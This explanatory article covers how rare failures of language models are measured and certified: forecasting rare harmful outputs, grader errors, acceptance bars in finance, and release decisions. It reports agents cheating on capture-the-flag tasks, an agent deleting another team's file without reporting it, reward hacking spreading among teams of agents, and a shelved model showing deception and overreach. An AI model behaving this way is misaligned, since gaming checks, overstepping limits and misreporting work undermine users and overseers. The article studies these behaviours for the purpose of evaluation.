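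These errors are hard to describe as failure modes. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Together, the 18 models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions in 11 of 324. A person would see all four as versions of the same task, so a restriction such as "not for spatial reasoning" would exclude many questions the models answer correctly, without explaining why they fail this one.

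Broad categories of error are easier to find. Two language models sorted the wrong answers by cause and agreed on 84 percent of them. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Images appear in 58 percent of the questions, which explains only part of that 73 percent.

These percentages don't measure error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. The exam is therefore more like a test for finding failures than a certification set. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

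### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability *p* that each test question produces a particular harmful output, even if it never does so during the test. They then convert *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions that score above *ψ* often falls almost linearly as *ψ* rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the worst score in a much larger set of questions.

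Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces the harmful output once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (both numbers are invented). Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A test of 1,000 questions could thus give warning of a question that produces the harmful output far more often than any question in the test.

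Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent underestimated the risk. Most of these tests defined the harmful output as one specific sentence, because calculating the probability of a given sentence takes little compute. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where to look for failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit.

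The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those the model receives in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would almost certainly not include one, but ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. If such prompts form a separate kind, the scores of ordinary prompts may not help predict them. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts of the risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

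Their remedy is to train the model until its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world with traps. But the training needs a large collection of inputs, and it presumably can't fix the forecast for a kind of input that nobody has collected, so the problem of unseen failure modes would remain.

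### Errors by the grader

An automated judge that makes few mistakes can still be useless for finding rare harms. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and perhaps the harmful one, and people then have to read every flagged answer. If the judge consistently misses one kind of harm, testing more answers won't reveal it.

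In *Humanity's First Exam*, one language model marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A second model, from another company, checked the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3 percent of them as possibly right. This suggests that few correct answers were marked wrong, but the audit didn't cover answers marked right, so it has the same bias as rechecking only the errors on a certification set.

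A grader can also check an answer correctly without detecting that the agent cheated to get it. In cybersecurity exercises, an agent usually passes by finding a secret string. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 such tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. In the other passes, the agent got the correct string by cheating, for example by looking up a published solution or reading the string from the test equipment. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating overall but didn't eliminate it, and four of the models cheated more.

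### Two bars in a regulated firm

For narrower tasks, the correct answers can be written down in advance. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested language models on six kinds of financial-services paperwork, such as copying fees out of fund documents and checking whether an account balances. The tests covered four models, each in three set-ups, for a total of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. Ahuja ran each combination three times and compared the results with two acceptance bars.

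The demonstration bar requires one fully correct run on one case, which is roughly what a manager sees in a pilot. The production bar has four parts:

- at least 99 percent of items correct over all cases and runs
- the same output every time for the same input
- at least 95 percent of quoted passages actually present in the source
- stated confidence that is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones

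Of the 72 combinations, 57 cleared the demonstration bar and 32 cleared the production bar. Most of the 25 that cleared only the demonstration bar were not accurate enough for production, but three failed solely because their answers varied between runs. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Every model copied fixed fields without error, but accuracy on account balances averaged only 80 percent.

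Even meeting the production bar is weak evidence of a 99 percent success rate. The study scored 5,093 items, about 71 per combination, but the three runs repeat the same cases, so each combination has only about 24 different items. With no errors on 24 independent items, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 12 percent. The bars are also one practitioner's view, as Ahuja acknowledges, and are not based on the harm a mistake would do.

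Ahuja also measured how much of the output a person would have to check to keep errors below 1 percent. When the model stated no confidence, the person had to check all of it. When the model had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, but errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 trials. Having the model check its own work lowered the share to 44 percent, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 trials.

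One answer key wrongly classed a client as meeting the size thresholds for a professional investor, when the client's figures were below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja had recalculated the statistics with a second, separately written program and checked every number in the paper against verified results. These checks passed because they tested only the arithmetic and relied on the key being correct. Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result. Ahuja then recalculated from the documents every key that could be calculated, but keys that depend on legal judgement can't be checked this way.

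### Rates for agents depend on the setting

An agent's errors include things it does as well as things it writes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

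An average of 0.8 percent could come entirely from one scenario in which the agent cheats in 20 percent of runs. A company that wants an agent to manage its storage needs to know the rate for that scenario. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs in practice.

Agents can cheat much more often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A rate measured on single agents would therefore be misleading for a team, and errors within a team are far from independent.

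### What a certificate could cover

For a narrow use, an assessor can treat a language model much like a classifier. The operational design domain might be fund documents in English, from which the model extracts twelve fields. The firm can sample these documents as they arrive, have people establish the right answers, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. Because the model may answer the same question differently each time, the firm can ask each question several times, but repeats don't count as new questions. The certificate would cover one version of the model with fixed instructions and tools, so if the supplier updated the model, it would need a new test.

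One such test evaluated CLEAR-Med, a system that answers questions about a database of 532 newborn babies. In *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026) asked its first component 25 questions five times each, and it answered 83 of the 125 correctly. Treating all 125 answers as independent would give a confidence interval of about 58 to 75 percent, but the researchers allowed for the repeats and reported 48 to 83 percent. Accuracy in either range is far too low for medical use, but the test lets an assessor see that.

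The full system adds automatic checks and a second model, and gives no answer if a problem remains after one attempt to fix it. Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every answer it gives satisfies the properties the checks cover, such as correct arithmetic, provided the checks are sound. The proof doesn't extend to clinical judgement, and they haven't yet tested the full system.

The case against certifying a model for open-ended use starts from Pai's definition of failure probability, which weights each input by how often it occurs. For a general-purpose model, how often an input occurs depends partly on the model itself. A more capable model attracts new uses, and people who want harmful answers look for weaknesses and share what they find. A prompt that was absent from last month's records could be common next week. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes.

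A developer with records of real use can keep sampling them to measure common mistakes. If competent people check the sample, it could support a claim such as "fewer than one answer in 10,000 last month gave a wrong drug dose". Sampling doesn't work for harms so severe that one case is too many, because the tests are too small and the people causing the harm adapt. An authority could therefore certify particular uses of a general-purpose model and require monitoring for common errors elsewhere, but a single error rate for the whole model would mean very little.

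### How developers decide instead

Developers of general-purpose models test for particular dangers, add safeguards and decide for themselves whether to release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, and it slowed the release and expanded its testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a limited set of organisations got it first, and only trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the danger was absent, which is how a safety case should work.

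OpenAI also applies these controls internally. Before its staff may use a model like Astra, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

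On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

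The decision shows that a developer can stop a commercially important release because of its own test results. Rejecting the model was easier to justify than approving it would have been. A few dozen clear cases of deception are enough to reject a model, but a few thousand runs without any can't rule out a rate of deception that would matter at a billion uses a day. The decision wasn't certification, because the developer chose the tests, set the standard for passing and judged the result.

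OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI trained it using what the failed tests revealed, an outside assessor would need new scenarios to judge it, just as a certification set needs replacing once developers have studied its errors.
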